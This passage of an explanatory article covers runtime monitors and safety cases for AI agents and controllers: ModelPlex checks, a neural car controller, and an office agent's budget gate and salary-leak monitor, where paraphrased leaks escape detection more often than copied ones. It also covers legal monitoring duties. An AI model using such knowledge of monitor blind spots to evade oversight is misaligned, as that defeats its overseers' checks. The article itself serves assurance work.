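A computer can evaluate this almost instantly. The derivation is itself a proof, so if the tank starts at a safe level and every check succeeds, the safety theorem applies to the real run as well as to the model.

Mitsch and Platzer use three versions of the check, including the *controller monitor* and the *model monitor*. The controller monitor examines a command before the valves move. If the command would set the flow to 1 liter per second at a level of 96, the monitor replaces it with one that the designers have proved safe. The model monitor compares the resulting level with the model's prediction. After 10 seconds at 0.2 liters per second, the level should have risen from 96 to 98, so a reading of 99 suggests a faulty valve. Real sensors are imprecise, so this check needs some tolerance.

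The *prediction monitor* allows for such faults in advance. If the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to 0.1 liters per second, a command of 0.4 could bring the level to 101, so the monitor permits only 0.3.

Whether safety is still guaranteed after a failed check depends on which check failed. If the monitor rejects a bad command, the system can replace it before it has any effect, so safety is preserved. If reality departs from the model, the monitor notices only from the effects. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that the fallback would keep the system safe if it took over when the departure began, but the alarm comes later than that. The prediction monitor accounts for this delay only if designers can state a limit on how far reality may depart from the model. Without such a limit, the fallback is still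 the best available response, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

An office can apply the same idea to its budget. The gate's proof depends on the assumption that every payment matches an approved order. The model monitor could be a program outside the agent's control that compares the bank's list of payments with those orders once an hour and freezes the card if a payment has no match. If unapproved payments can total at most 3 units in an hour, the gate should cap approved orders at 97 units. This reserve serves the same purpose as the prediction monitor. Total spending then stays within 100 units even if the assumption fails, provided that the bank reports payments promptly and the freeze takes effect immediately. As with the earlier alarm threshold, no reserve is enough if a single payment can be of any size.

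### A neural network at the wheel

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied ModelPlex to a neural network that drives a simulated car by braking, accelerating or doing neither. They proved a rule for keeping a safe distance and derived a check on the network's choices from it. They tested the car 1,000 times behind another car that braked hard, always starting from a situation where a crash was avoidable. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of the runs. With the check, it never crashed, whether the system replaced unsafe choices with a fixed fallback or with the network's highest-ranked safe choice.

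The proof hardly depends on how the network works, which makes the method promising for other learned systems. But the study also shows the difficulty of monitoring assumptions. The simulator departed from the written specification so often that the full model monitor would have switched off one version of the protection in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the proof covered the car's current state. Because the proof strictly applies only to the specification, the absence of crashes in the simulator is partly a test result.

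In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action lowered the car's target speed by one notch, so a car traveling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues avoided this by training their own network with direct control of braking. The discrepancy is a good argument for assumption monitoring, since a proof that assumes braking slows the car does not apply when the brake command speeds it up.

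*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) takes a related approach for controllers whose safety argument is a neural network. Verifying such a network for every possible state can be impractical, so the method verifies it while the system runs, only for states a short distance ahead.

### When the absence of alarms misleads

Detection can give false comfort too, because people assume a system is safe when no problems are detected. After better training, Prebet and colleagues' second network completed 1,000 random test runs behind a braking car without a crash. A verification program then searched for situations in which the network would choose badly. Simulations based on its findings produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The earlier tests had missed these failures because they rarely reached the dangerous situations.

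A few of the crashes, 221 in all, would have happened even with emergency braking, although the proof had ruled that out. They occurred because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse.

How much should a quiet period count, then? Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose an answer for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is a camera system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. A monitor examines 10 frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the system misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. With r good frames and s violations, the weights are

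belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Ten good frames give 83% belief and leave 17% uncertain. Seven good frames and three violations give 58% belief and 25% disbelief. The method then combines these weights with the existing confidence in the claim. That confidence rises gradually during periods without violations but drops immediately after a violation, by more than ordinary statistics would lower it.

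This asymmetry is sensible, but the method can still treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. In the published procedure, a frame with no cones counts as a good frame, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. The simulator also supplies the true positions of the cones, whereas on a real road a missed cone might leave no trace in the record. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest letting uncertainty grow again when no new evidence arrives, which would help.

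A week without alarms from the office's message monitor should count as evidence only if the monitor had something to catch. The office could plant invented salaries in a test file, have a test agent leak them in various paraphrases and count the alarms. Tracking the results requires software that can count. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, a common rule language for monitors can express "an alarm sounds within ten steps" but not a limit on an error rate over the past month.

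An overall detection rate can hide a weakness. A monitor that catches 882 of 900 copied salaries but only 40 of 100 paraphrased ones still catches 92% overall. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) recommends estimating the failure rate separately for each kind of situation. For a car's camera, three yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, strong wind and darkness, give eight situations. Each estimate has its own uncertainty, so engineers can see which situations they have little evidence for. They can then weight the rates by how often each situation occurs to get an overall figure.

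### How to word the claims

In a safety case, a proof can support the claim that the agent cannot do something, provided that certain conditions hold. Detection can support the claim that the monitor caught a given share of the cases in a sample. The detection claim belongs in the past tense because a test result describes cases that have already happened. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues found that the detector caught 2,334 of the 2,440 cones in their test. Saying that it "is 96% reliable" would be a prediction about roads that nobody has tested.

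With invented figures for the tests, the office's safety case might contain these claims:

| Hazard | Claim |
|---|---|
| Overspending | The agent cannot spend more than 100 units, provided that every payment passes through the gate, unapproved payments stay below 3 units an hour, and the freeze works |
| Permanent loss of a shared file | The agent cannot destroy a shared file within 30 days, provided that its account has no other way to delete or overwrite files and the store works |
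| Leaking salaries | In October's test, the monitor caught 882 of 900 copied salaries and 40 of 100 paraphrased ones |
| Bad advice | No claim about quality; the manager gets two outside quotes before signing any lease |

Each condition after "provided that" needs a responsible party and, where possible, a runtime check. Ciliberto and colleagues record which party is responsible for each assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly recommends linking every safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, and recording during operation whether the assumptions still hold.

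Without such a record, a conditional claim can remain true while the danger grows. Under the contracts that Xiao and colleagues use, an agent also counts as complying whenever the assumption about its surroundings is false. If a contract assumes that the approval service answers correctly, and the service has been giving wrong answers all week, a report of "no contract violations" is correct but useless. The report has to state separately whether the assumption holds.

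Claims can also conflict. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that components verified individually may not be safe together, because their assumptions can be incompatible. The office agent, for example, ordered the chair twice after a crash because the budget gate relied on a ledger that the recovery software had rolled back.

Carefully worded claims make updates easier to handle. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes methods that identify which parts of a safety case an update or a persistent alarm affects. The office has to repeat the leak test if it changes its language model and recheck the budget claim if it changes its bank, but neither change requires it to do both. Research on whether evidence remains valid over time is still limited. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262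 papers on validating AI agents and related systems, and classified only 14 as mainly about this question.

### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires several kinds of monitoring for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants but probably not an agent that only orders paper. These systems must record events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to interrupt them. Providers must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Organizations that use such a system must monitor it and suspend it if it presents a serious risk.

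These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Makers of medical devices already have comparable duties. Mirto and colleagues explain that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires companies to monitor their products after sale and document the results. Official guidance on how these requirements interact with the AI Act isn't legally binding. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on planning changes to AI-enabled devices in advance, but its guidance on managing such software throughout its life is still a draft.

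UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, comes closer to the approach described here. As Herd, Heinemann and colleagues explain, it attaches *safety performance indicators* to individual claims in a safety case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it counts as evidence that the claim is false. Some indicators, such as the number of accidents, measure harm that has already occurred, while others, such as the number of uncertain classifications, can give an early warning.

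The AI Act's duties are broader and leave more decisions to the provider. They don't set a maximum miss rate or response time that applies to every high-risk system, or require proof that a gate covers every relevant action. A provider could have thorough logs and a working stop button and still learn about a leaked salary file only when it reads the logs the following week.
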